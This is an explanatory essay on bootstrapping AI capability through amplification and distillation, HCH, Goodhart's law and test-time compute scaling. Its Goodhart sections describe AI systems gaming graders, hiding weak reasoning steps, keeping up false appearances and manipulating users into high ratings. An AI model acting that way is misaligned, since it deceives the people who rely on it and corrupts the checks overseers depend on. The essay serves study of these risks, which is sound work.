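# Bootstrapping toward general intelligence by reflection, longer deliberation and consultation, and the risk of Goodharting

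## What amplification, bootstrapping and Goodhart's law mean

In artificial intelligence research, *amplification* means getting better answers from a system of limited ability by spending more effort on each one. The system can think for longer, review its work, or consult others. *Bootstrapping* means training a new system on those better answers, so that it starts where the old one left off, then amplifying the new system and repeating the process. Some researchers hope this loop could make machines much more capable, perhaps even generally intelligent. A standing doubt is that the loop depends on someone or something deciding which answers are better. *Goodhart's law*, which comes from economics, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people optimize hard for it.

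### Policies and how to amplify them

A *policy* is a rule that maps a system's inputs to its outputs. A language model answering questions is a policy, and so is a person answering questions. A policy doesn't have to be skilled, so a program that gives a blank reply to every input also counts. Amplifying a policy means using it many times, or for longer, inside a larger procedure that gives better answers than the policy does alone. The procedure takes more time and resources than the original policy, often far more.

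In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of a hypothetical question-answering system that replies "I don't know" when asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with access to the system and twenty seconds can still get the answer by asking other questions. The person first asks how to measure solubility, and learns that it's done by finding how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

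The system already had the facts but could not put them together. In the salt and sugar example, a person chose the questions and did the one division, so it is fair to object that the person did the thinking and used the system as a reference book. But a good enough copy of the system could also choose the questions. The more serious problem is that the procedure doesn't check the individual answers. If the system had put salt at 3,600 grams, the person would have reported the opposite conclusion with the same confidence.

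To define "better", Christiano counted one policy as at least as good as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise. This is a sensible working definition, but it makes the whole method depend on somebody's opinion.

People amplify themselves all the time through deliberation, reflection and consultation. *Deliberation* means one system thinking longer about a question before it answers. Someone who can't multiply 17 by 24 at a glance can do it in a minute with pencil and paper. *Reflection* means examining an answer, or the method behind it, and revising, as when a writer rereads a letter and fixes a contradiction. *Consultation* means putting questions to others and using their replies, as when a family doctor asks a cardiologist about an odd heart trace. Software can also consult copies of itself, though a copy is likely to share the original's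 blind spots.

The distinctions between reflection, longer deliberation and consultation are loose. In the simplest scheme that Christiano described, one copy of a policy writes a hint and a second copy reads it before answering. One could describe this as a consultation between two copies or as a single system thinking for twice as long.

### Distillation and the loop

Running a hundred copies of a model for every question takes a lot of computation. The usual way to reduce it while keeping the quality is *distillation*, which means training a fast model on a large number of questions to give the slow system's answers directly. In the solubility example, the fast model would learn to answer "sugar, about six times" without working through litres and grams.

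If the training works, the fast model is now better than the policy that began the process. Amplifying it should produce something better still, which another round of distillation can make fast again. Alternating amplification and distillation in this way is called bootstrapping, because each round starts from the result of the last. Christiano once used "bootstrapping" for amplification itself, but dropped it because the word was too broad and already widely used. The Go program AlphaGo Zero followed the same pattern of alternation. Christiano used "reachability" for the separate question of how far such a loop can get from a given starting point.

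In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei developed a version in which a human expert coordinates several copies of a model. At first the model answers at random, so its answers to the expert's subquestions are useless. The expert can still answer some easy questions unaided, and the model learns to copy those answers. The expert can then give the model the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and the model learns the answers to those harder questions too. As the process repeats, the team of expert and copies always stays modestly ahead of the model learning from it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account of the same work, uses network security as an example. A person can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Nobody can manage every detail of defending a large network,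 but a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact, and then split those tasks again.

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, one of which was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes and 128 links. The model learned only from demonstrations of how to break each problem up and recombine the pieces, and from answers that the loop itself produced. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. Tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough, whereas direct training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program stood in for the human expert, and each problem was one that a program could split up. The result is good evidence that the loop can remain stable but, as the three researchers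 pointed out, no evidence that people can break up economic policy or scientific research in the same way.

### Verifiers, ground truth and proxies

A loop like this is useful only if something in it favours good answers over bad ones. A *verifier* is anything that judges whether an answer is good, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. Some verifiers provide *ground truth*, a verdict on correctness that does not depend on the opinion of the system being judged. The final score of a game of Go and a check that a list of numbers is in order are both ground truth. Other tasks, such as labelling photographs, need a person to do or judge them. OpenAI lists designing a complicated transit system among the harder tasks that are too big for a person to do or judge.

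In the hard cases people usually fall back on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the thing they care about. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, an easily measured proxy for the hopelessly complicated matter of long-term benefit to society. The two may be correlated well enough in ordinary conditions, but an agent that trains hard to maximise satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

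Their own scheme has no explicit score to maximise. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the expert chooses subquestions and combines the replies. This removes one proxy but arguably introduces another, since the loop now converges on whatever an expert with limited time will accept as a good combination.

The distinction between ground truth and proxy matters for attempts to reach general intelligence. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware of earlier work by a researcher named Gubrud, and people have argued about its meaning ever since. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework requires systems to be both highly capable and highly general. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to measure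 it with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disagrees with both. It argues that human cognition is a poor yardstick because it is not general in any meaningful way, and that no system with finite resources could perform at or above human level across so wide a range.

For thinking about bootstrapping, we can define general intelligence more roughly as competence across most intellectual tasks, including those without a checkable answer. Tasks without a checkable answer cause most of the difficulty. When a loop trains a system to play Go or prove theorems, ground truth is available in every round to catch its mistakes. But a loop meant to improve a system at advising a government, or at telling a promising research question from a dull one, has to rely largely on proxies.

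### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The best-known version is from a 1997 paper on university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. They often occur together but have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

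*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a proxy is never exactly the goal. A high score reflects real quality plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. If a model drafts a hundred answers and keeps the one that a grader scores highest, that answer is probably good, but the grader probably also overrates it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, because if nothing else goes wrong, the top-scoring answer is still the best choice, though not as good as its score suggests.

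In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A grader that learned its standards from one-page answers may be useless on the fifty-page answer that a model produces after long deliberation. The grader's rule may have been an approximation that happened to fit short answers, or quality may depend on different things at fifty pages, such as whether the end agrees with the beginning. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for both explanations, and give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change in behaviour is sharp and comes only as the system scales up.

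*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy directly and the action does nothing for the goal. Suppose that longer answers tend to be better because well-informed writers have more to say. A model that revises its draft by adding paragraphs will then raise its score without making the answer more informative. The link between length and quality comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of learned graders that uses the term more loosely. It also counts merely picking the longest of several answers as causal, and predicts that the results will look much like regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions. Their usage is more helpful for amplification because it separates rewriting a draft to raise its score, which is an intervention, from choosing among finished drafts, which is selection. Reflection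 is therefore open to a failure that plain sampling avoids.

The *adversarial* variant needs a second agent with goals of its own, though that agent need not be hostile. For example, if one of several copies in a consultation was trained with rewards for having its answer chosen, it may leave out a step it could not justify, because the grader penalises visible gaps. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" in this variant. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them, so the regulator's own incentive created the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study of graders, says its models were too weak for strategies of this kind and warns that the regularities it measured might break down once models became capable of them.

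According to Manheim and Garrabrant, how much damage this does depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. A bootstrapping loop can add more of that power with every round. If the grader overrates an answer in a single amplification, the result is one bad answer. In a loop, the next model trains on that answer, picks up whatever made the grader overrate it, and then writes the drafts from which the grader will choose next time. The scores go up whether or not the answers improve. For any such loop, one therefore has to ask whether each round improves the system or only its ability to satisfy the grader.

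## When repeated amplification can keep climbing

Even with a perfect grader, one that never rates a worse system above a better one, the loop could still stall. Each round might add less than the one before, or the system might meet a kind of task that it can't do however it organises its abilities. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (republished in 2019), the essay with the salt and sugar example, offers a way to separate what a loop can reach from what it can't.

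### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano started from the premise that nobody can write down exactly what we want from a powerful AI system. Copying people isn't enough, because we want the system to do better than people. Any goal simple enough to state precisely, such as "pick the winning move", leaves out nearly everything we care about. It may be easier to say how to improve a policy than to describe the ideal one.

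In Christiano's set-up, the starting policy, A, takes a second to run, while the procedure that implements its amplification, A⁺, may take a day. During that day, people can run any number of copies of A, let the copies communicate with one another, use other tools, or do the work themselves without A. They may have to respond to a series of inputs, and after the day ends, the procedure returns a blank response to every later input. Both time limits are arbitrary, but the gap between them is large enough for a single copy of A to run 86,400 times in a day.

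Christiano writes A ⪰ B when people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every likely situation. Many pairs have no ranking under this definition. If A is the better lawyer and B the better chemist, neither ranks above the other. A commenter on the essay suggested averaging over situations, which would rank every pair, but an average can hide a rare disaster.

A policy C is *reachable* from A if a chain of policies leads from A to C, and amplifying each policy before C gives a result at least as good as the next policy in the chain. In symbols, the chain is A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, with A₀ = A, Aₙ = C, and Aᵢ⁺ ⪰ Aᵢ₊₁ at every step. Every policy in the chain must also run with little compute, for instance by fitting into a ten-layer neural network, but the amplified versions can take up to the whole day. Each link therefore goes from a fast policy to its slow amplified version, then to another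 fast policy that is no better than the amplified one, which is the pattern of amplification and distillation.

Christiano also described the chain as one in which each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the previous one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the two descriptions differ when some pairs of policies can't be ranked. An amplified lawyer isn't at least as good as the chemist, but the chemist is no better than the amplified lawyer either. The looser wording would therefore let the chemist follow the lawyer in the chain, even though amplifying the lawyer hadn't produced the chemist's knowledge.

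Even under the stricter definition, a reachable policy may be hard to reach in practice, because the best chain may pass through a policy that is worse than the best one available. A worse policy sometimes amplifies better. For example, a system that knows less but explains its reasoning may help a team more than a more knowledgeable one that gives only final answers. Chris Leong, another commenter, objected that the definition is of little use without a way to choose which lesser policy to amplify, and doubted that this problem was tractable. That objection seems right for building systems. The definition is more useful for negative results, since if C is not reachable, no choice of intermediate policies will lead to it.

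Christiano calls the negative result an *obstruction*, which is a split of all the policies that take little compute to run into a lower group and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one at least as good as any policy in the upper group. An obstruction exists whenever some policy is out of reach, because the reachable policies can form the lower group and the rest the upper one. An obstruction can also take the form of a number that amplification can't push past some threshold, such as how many facts of a certain kind a policy knows. Ideally, researchers would find an amplification method and an obstruction that match, so that the method reaches every policy in the lower group and the obstruction proves that no policy in the upper group can be reached.

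Christiano's example of an obstruction involves a secret function that only one person knows and can read out at one bit per second. Suppose it assigns yes or no, with no pattern, to each of about a million (2²⁰) code numbers. If the person who knows it takes part in the amplification, a question about one code number takes a second to answer. A question about the whole table, such as whether there are more yeses than noes, takes twelve days, which is too long because the procedure has only one.

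The loop can still answer the question in two rounds, even though one round fails. Distillation can produce a fast policy that has memorised the individual entries, and in the next round many copies of that policy can recite the table in parallel while another copy counts. But with 2⁴⁰ code numbers, the reading would take about 35,000 years, and no small network could hold the table. And if the person with the secret takes no part, amplification can't recover any entries except by luck, because thinking harder about a patternless function doesn't help, however many rounds follow.

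Amplification can combine what its participants know and work out the consequences, but it needs an outside source for facts that don't follow from what they know. A loop in which a model only consults itself has no such source. Christiano's definition allows the people to use other tools, and an experiment or a library would count as one.

### From nothing to a fixed point

The loop can start from a policy that gives a blank reply to everything, which Christiano writes as ∅. Amplifying it gives ∅⁺, which is whatever people can do from scratch in a day. Let H be what one person can do in a day with every tool except the policy being amplified. Then ∅⁺ is a simple procedure that uses H, and the next amplification, ∅⁺⁺, is a procedure that uses H and ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ uses only H, we can substitute its procedure into ∅⁺⁺, which then also uses only H. The same substitution works after any number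 of rounds.

These procedures are short to describe but take far too much labor to run directly. If each person asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification require about 10³⁰ people, so the loop needs distillation. In toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues, running the hand-written decompositions directly as a recursive program was inefficient on all five tasks, while the trained model answered quickly.

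The substitution also shows why repeated amplification doesn't automatically make a weak starting policy strong. The blank policy contributes nothing, so every ability in the final system comes from H, the computation, or whatever the training adds. Christiano had listed two reasons to think amplification is easier than building a good system outright: the starting policy is only slightly weaker than the goal, and amplification can spend a day on what the policy does in a second. Shah accepted the second reason but not the first. Shah pointed out that if people could efficiently turn any weak policy into a stronger one, they could start with a neural network with random weights and solve the whole problem by repeating the process. So a method that efficiently improves *any* weak policy would be as hard to find as a way to build a good system outright. Shah made an exception for a starting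 policy that is already strong, such as a person working on short inputs for a short time.

Christiano argues that, under some simple assumptions, the sequence ∅, ∅⁺, ∅⁺⁺ and so on converges to a limit, which he writes as Ω. Roughly, the assumptions have to ensure that the answers at the top of a very deep tree of people don't depend on what is at the bottom. Amplifying Ω gives Ω again, so it is a *fixed point*. No computer could run Ω, but its definition is short and depends only on H and the amplification procedure. A loop of this kind can't reach a policy that does a task Ω can't do.

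This limit is very similar to *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) defines it using a person named Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano proposed HCH as the best available way to make a person's "enlightened judgment" precise, while granting that it had plenty of problems. The definition leaves open who the person is and how long each copy gets to think.

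Richard Kennaway, commenting on the essay, noted that if the real Hugh passes the question to the machine, every copy must do the same, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer the question if he can and otherwise split it into smaller ones. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that three lemmas would settle it and send each lemma to a copy. A copy who can't prove a lemma splits it into smaller lemmas, and this continues until the lemmas are easy to prove. Copies then pass the proofs back up the tree. They can also report that they made no progress, and can pass down a record of how far the splitting has gone, in case the questions start to repeat. The method is wasteful, since copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

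A second difficulty is that more than one machine can fit the definition. If lazy Hugh simply repeats whatever the machine replies, a machine that always says yes fits as well as one that always says no. A commenter called cousin_it raised a more worrying case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, and so would reproduce itself at every level once in place. Christiano agreed that when the chains of questions never end, the definition has a whole class of solutions, and that ruling out the bad ones takes work. Building up from blanks avoids the problem for lazy Hugh, who then always returns blanks. It is less clear that it protects a real training loop, in which a model might stumble on a very persuasive answer by mistake and later rounds might preserve it.

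Any version that someone could build also has a limit on how capable it can become. Christiano's simplest variant replaces the perfect imitation of Hugh with an algorithm that predicts what Hugh would say after consulting the same algorithm. By definition, this system can't be more capable than the predictor. Christiano did not know whether it would match the predictor's abilities, and guessed that it probably would not. He also expected that the more guarded a person is about what the copies tell them, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to keep reflecting that person's interests.

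### Many short days and one long life

People often describe HCH as a stand-in for what one person would conclude after thinking for a very long time, but it is easier to be optimistic about the person. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress a hundred times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120, three drops lower, could prove it in two billion years. These premises are guesses, and the hundred-to-one ratio would break down if people below some level could not grasp a necessary idea at all. Even if the premises hold, the argument is about one person who remembers what they have learned, whereas no copy in HCH works for longer than its allotted time.

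Christiano illustrated the difference with the task of writing a very good textbook on general relativity, where H is a person who has never seen calculus and lasts one day. Probably no sequence of lessons could teach that person the theory in a day. So the copies of H must write a correct textbook with the understanding somehow spread across all of them, although no single copy understands the subject. Christiano thought this sounded hard. He also pointed out that a failure here would count against the whole method. Finding a way for copies of H to work together is easier than finding an amplification procedure that leads to it, so if the first is impossible, the second is too.

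Christiano was more hopeful elsewhere. The commenter cousin_it asked what HCH could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day each. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go "from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass along pointers to material, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work, so the total number of hours isn't the problem. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level would spend their day doing. Christiano didn't answer in that discussion, which makes his guess hard to assess.

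Some tasks suit this arrangement. In one of Christiano and colleagues' toy problems, the model had to apply a scrambling of 64 items up to 64 times in a row and say where one item ended up. One copy of the model can ask a second copy where the item is after 32 rounds, then ask a third where it goes in the next 32, and neither needs to know why it is being asked. Relativity seems different, because choosing the right subquestion about curved space already requires understanding quite a lot about it.

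The same disagreement came up when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed that non-experts practise supervising AI models that know more than they do. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this would be easy, and compared the task to that of a business owner who needs a good contract but can't judge the lawyer's draft. Shah suggested that the owner could in principle study the relevant law for a year, and that a team of, say, 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner might do as well as the owner would after that year of study. Wentworth asked why anyone thought that many copies would match one person with more time.

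Cotra answered with the example of buying a house. The buyer could choose from hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety, price and whether one can walk to the shops. A buyer with unlimited time would visit them all, but one with many clones could have each clone check one feature of one neighbourhood and report to another clone, who judges that neighbourhood as a whole. Clones would then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs, eliminating one each time, until one was left for the original buyer.

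Wentworth replied that this assumes problems divide into parts. Cotra agreed, and said the plan needed this mainly for one problem, judging how good an AI system's proposed action is. House-hunting divides well because safety in one neighbourhood has little to do with prices in another. But dividing it may still lose something, because a person who walks around forty neighbourhoods often changes her mind about what she wants, and a clone who has looked only at parking in one of them has no reason to.

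Wentworth described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Each member thinks only for a short time but has underlings, who have underlings of their own, so the total amount of thinking may be vast. How damaging the comparison is depends on why bureaucracies fail. If the main cause is office politics, HCH should do better, since copies of one person have little to compete over. If the main cause is that no superior can write instructions that cover every odd case a subordinate will meet, HCH has the same problem, and a deeper tree gives it more places to occur.

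Shah did not insist on the strict equivalence. Shah said the argument needs only that a large team of non-expert copies could be as capable as an expert, and that the picture of one person thinking for a long time is mostly there to make that plausible. Wentworth found this version more sensible. It replaces the question of what one person could do in a very long life with the question of what a team could do together, which the research organisation Ought set out to study with real people.

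Christiano gave a similar answer. If all goes well, he said, one can think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time, but nobody knows whether all will go well, and it isn't even clear what it would mean for a person to think for 10,000 years. When we imagine a person thinking for that long, we presume that they still have good values at the end. Christiano acknowledged that this wouldn't automatically be true of HCH, or of a person who really lived for 10,000 years.

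### Whether good parts make a good whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes replies from Christiano. Overall, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had an answer to each individual objection, but that the answers did not seem to fit together into one scheme that works. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but disagreed about how severe they were.

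A system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker in a room follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Searle argued that since the person understands no Chinese, neither does the room. Yudkowsky thinks the room does understand Chinese, but that the person inside can't even use it to order the dish they like. Similarly, good people could carry out the steps of a computation without knowing what it does, and their goodness would have no effect on the result. Letting them break the rules when they saw fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when they ought to.

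Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that good parts make a good whole. He thinks specific optimisation pressures make a system go wrong, so his plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. This assumption is narrower than the one Yudkowsky attacked. But Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, which would put the project "back to square one". It is still an open question whether people can keep adding ability while avoiding this. Proposals such as recursive quantilizers try to help by limiting the selection pressure in each round.

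A related critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, explains why repetition makes this harder. A spam filter that is aligned when it can only sort messages might stop being aligned if it could also send them, so alignment holds for certain tasks and powers. It may be fairly easy to ensure that each new system remains safe on the old system's tasks with the old system's options. But the loop is meant to move on to larger tasks with more options, where that safety doesn't automatically carry over. According to the critique, a loop with only imperfect local checks at each step takes a random walk through possible minds, and there is no particular reason to expect it to end up somewhere good.

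According to a reply beneath the critique, Christiano expects each system to try to be helpful and keep the user in control, not to hold a complete and correct set of values. An error in that disposition might be easier to notice and repair than an error in a list of values. If so, later rounds could correct earlier errors instead of compounding them. The reply also says that this advantage might be illusory.

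Yudkowsky's second objection, in the MIRI exchange, is about ability. He asked how any number of clever workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop could invent *Hessian-free optimisation*. This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives. Yudkowsky chose it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design, and people who don't know calculus would be even less likely to come up with one. He could see the workers succeeding only if they blindly operated some larger program that did the understanding for them, and then their good intentions would not control what it did. He was not sure that one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent the wheel.

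Christiano proposed testing the disagreement by experiment. He thought a system of short-lived workers could do things that looked even harder to him, but inventing new algorithms was then far beyond machine learning, so he wanted to find simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results. Models have since found new algorithms, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because those models learned calculus in training. A fair test would need workers who lack the key concept and can't acquire it in the time they have.

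Yudkowsky also questioned whether the success of Go programs supports the plan. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, trains a network to predict what the search will find, and then searches again with the better network. Each round helps because the rules of Go determine who won. Yudkowsky imagined instead a network that picks a somewhat better move the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run that one for another 200 steps, and train again. Nothing outside the network measures whether its play is getting better. If the original network stops improving after a while, this procedure only reaches the same plateau sooner.

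Christiano conceded the main point, that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he believes people eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person has only a short time. Yudkowsky was willing to grant something like this for a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But the training needs many examples of people at work, and nobody can collect enough if each example takes a month, so each person gets one day. Christiano's reply therefore depends on many people working for a day each being able to match what one person could do over a long life, which neither he nor the others who discussed it had shown.

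The last dispute is about how well a model can copy the people it learns from. A perfect copy of a good person would also be good, and Yudkowsky found this the most interesting idea in the proposal. But copying someone exactly can be harder than surpassing them. It is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a famous nineteenth-century Go player, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. An AI system that could copy a person perfectly would probably have to be dangerously capable before the plan began.

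An imperfect copy is more realistic, but the loop then makes imperfect copies of teams of imperfect copies, and Yudkowsky saw no guarantee that the original person's decency would survive. Christiano did not expect perfect copies. He would accept copies much less able than the original as long as they never pursued harmful aims, and he hoped that a smarter overseer could detect hidden extra aims in their output. Such copies will make many mistakes, and he acknowledged that amplification would have to make up for them. For the loop to keep gaining ability, each round of teamwork must add more than the next round of copying loses, and the copies must keep their good intentions. The exchange includes no estimate of how much ability each round would add or lose.

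## Thinking longer about a question

Researchers have measured how much more capable a single language model becomes when it thinks for longer before it answers, which is the simplest form of amplification.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it writes the next token. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that, the model has to guess or use a memorised answer.

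Writing out the steps lets a model do more sequential computation than its layers allow for a single token. A model multiplying 17 by 24 can write that 17 times 20 is 340, and that text becomes part of its input when it works out 17 times 4. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can do up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. Current models don't need this for simple arithmetic, but the same mechanism lets them write proofs several pages long.

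A model's mistakes also become input to its later steps. If it writes 350 instead of 340, everything after that builds on the wrong number unless the model corrects it. If each step is right 97% of the time and no errors are corrected, a chain of 23 steps has slightly less than an even chance of being right throughout.

The computation a trained model uses to answer questions is called *inference compute* or *test-time compute*. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to use more of it: long chains of thought, parallel sampling, tree search and correction over several turns. Only a long chain of thought is deliberation in the narrow sense. Parallel sampling produces many answers, so it also requires a way to pick one.

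### How much more thinking buys

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates the returns to longer thinking from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, using about 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, about 30 points, which works out to about nine points per doubling. If a score of 20% costs $1 per question, 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100.

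Ord found almost the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and roughly the same slope for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. But with some combinations of model, method and test, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly. The slope also depends on how much a test's questions vary in difficulty. The score would jump over a narrow range of compute if they were all about equally hard, and rise slowly if they ranged from trivial to impossible. The hundredfold figure is therefore a rule of thumb for a certain kind of benchmark, and is little guide to how much wiser a model gets by thinking longer.

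*Reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, gives smaller returns on compute than longer thinking does. In the o1 charts, 100 times more training compute raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. This slope is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. All these training curves come from one company, since developers often keep such data confidential.

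The benefit of more inference compute depends partly on training. Ord compares Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, an earlier model without the reasoning training. With chains of thought of equal length, Sonnet 3.6 was only slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from chains about 30 times longer, but Sonnet 3.7 could use such long chains well only because of the reinforcement learning. Some of the gain shown in the charts as coming from inference is therefore due to training.

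Reasoning training and longer chains of reasoning also differ in who pays and when. Ord estimates that the first round of reasoning training added about 1% to the cost of building a model, whereas chains 30 times longer multiply the cost of every answer by 30. Distillation can spare a developer the repeated cost if the new model keeps the gain.

An earlier essay by Ord, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule for comparing inference with *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. With both measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, the rule is:

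effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A model that gets 1,000 times more inference compute should perform like one with about 126 times more pre-training compute. According to Ord, each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute, so thinking 1,000 times longer should improve a model by roughly one generation. Reinforcement learning alone would have to be scaled up by a factor of something like a million to give the same improvement.

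The 0.7 is a middle value among estimates that range from 0.5 to 1. The essay warns that the rule can hide large differences between tasks.

### When a fixed model stops improving

One of those estimates comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board. The networks learned by the AlphaZero method, in which a tree search like AlphaGo's runs the network on each position. Jones saved copies of the networks at many stages of training, then tested some of the copies with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

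Each saved network's playing strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, rising steeply in the middle and flattening at the top. Training and search could also substitute for each other. With ten times more training, a player could do about 15 times less search and play equally well, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search only has to find a good move in the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

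At Jones's rate, 100 times more training has about the same effect as 225 times more search. Ord cites Jones for a figure of roughly 1,000, so the rate is uncertain by a factor of about four even before anyone applies it to language models.

A likely reason for the plateau is that the search relies on the same network throughout. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, examining more of them repeats the error. The pseudonymous writer Gwern interprets Jones this way in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, comparing search to a stimulant that raises the score at once but "asymptotes hard", after which only a smarter model helps. Computers could examine more chess positions per second than a grandmaster long before they played better than one, because the difficulty was choosing which positions to examine.

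Jones's result is weaker evidence about deliberation than this makes it sound. Unlike a chain of thought, a tree search can't change its method halfway. Some of the flattening may also have occurred because Jones's best players were already about as good as a program that plays perfectly on those boards, which left little room for more search to help.

The Forethought essay reports that many methods of using more inference compute in language models reach a point where adding more no longer improves performance. It contrasts these with OpenAI's o3, whose performance on ARC-AGI had not levelled off at 10,000 times the compute used by the small model o1-mini. But that comparison covers several models with different training, so it doesn't show how much any one of them would have improved by thinking longer.

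### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Once accuracy has plateaued, extra thinking only wastes money. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy, a pattern they call *inverse scaling*. They tested nine reasoning models in two ways. In the controlled test, they asked the model to think for a given length. In the natural test, they let the model choose how long to think, collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

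The study's simplest task gives a statement such as "you have an apple and an orange", adds up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, or irrelevant pieces of computer code, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but as its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability sentences and to about 80% with the code. When DeepSeek's R1 chose how long to reason about questions with five probability sentences, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions, and in tests that controlled reasoning length, its accuracy with the code rose as it reasoned longer.

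The written reasoning suggests how this happens. The models tried to use everything in the question, so they would start with the irrelevant numbers, consider the simple answer and then go back to the numbers. In a variant, the question resembled a famous puzzle. One version mentioned a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and began solving it, although the answer was one. Adding irrelevant sentences tended to improve accuracy here, most clearly for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

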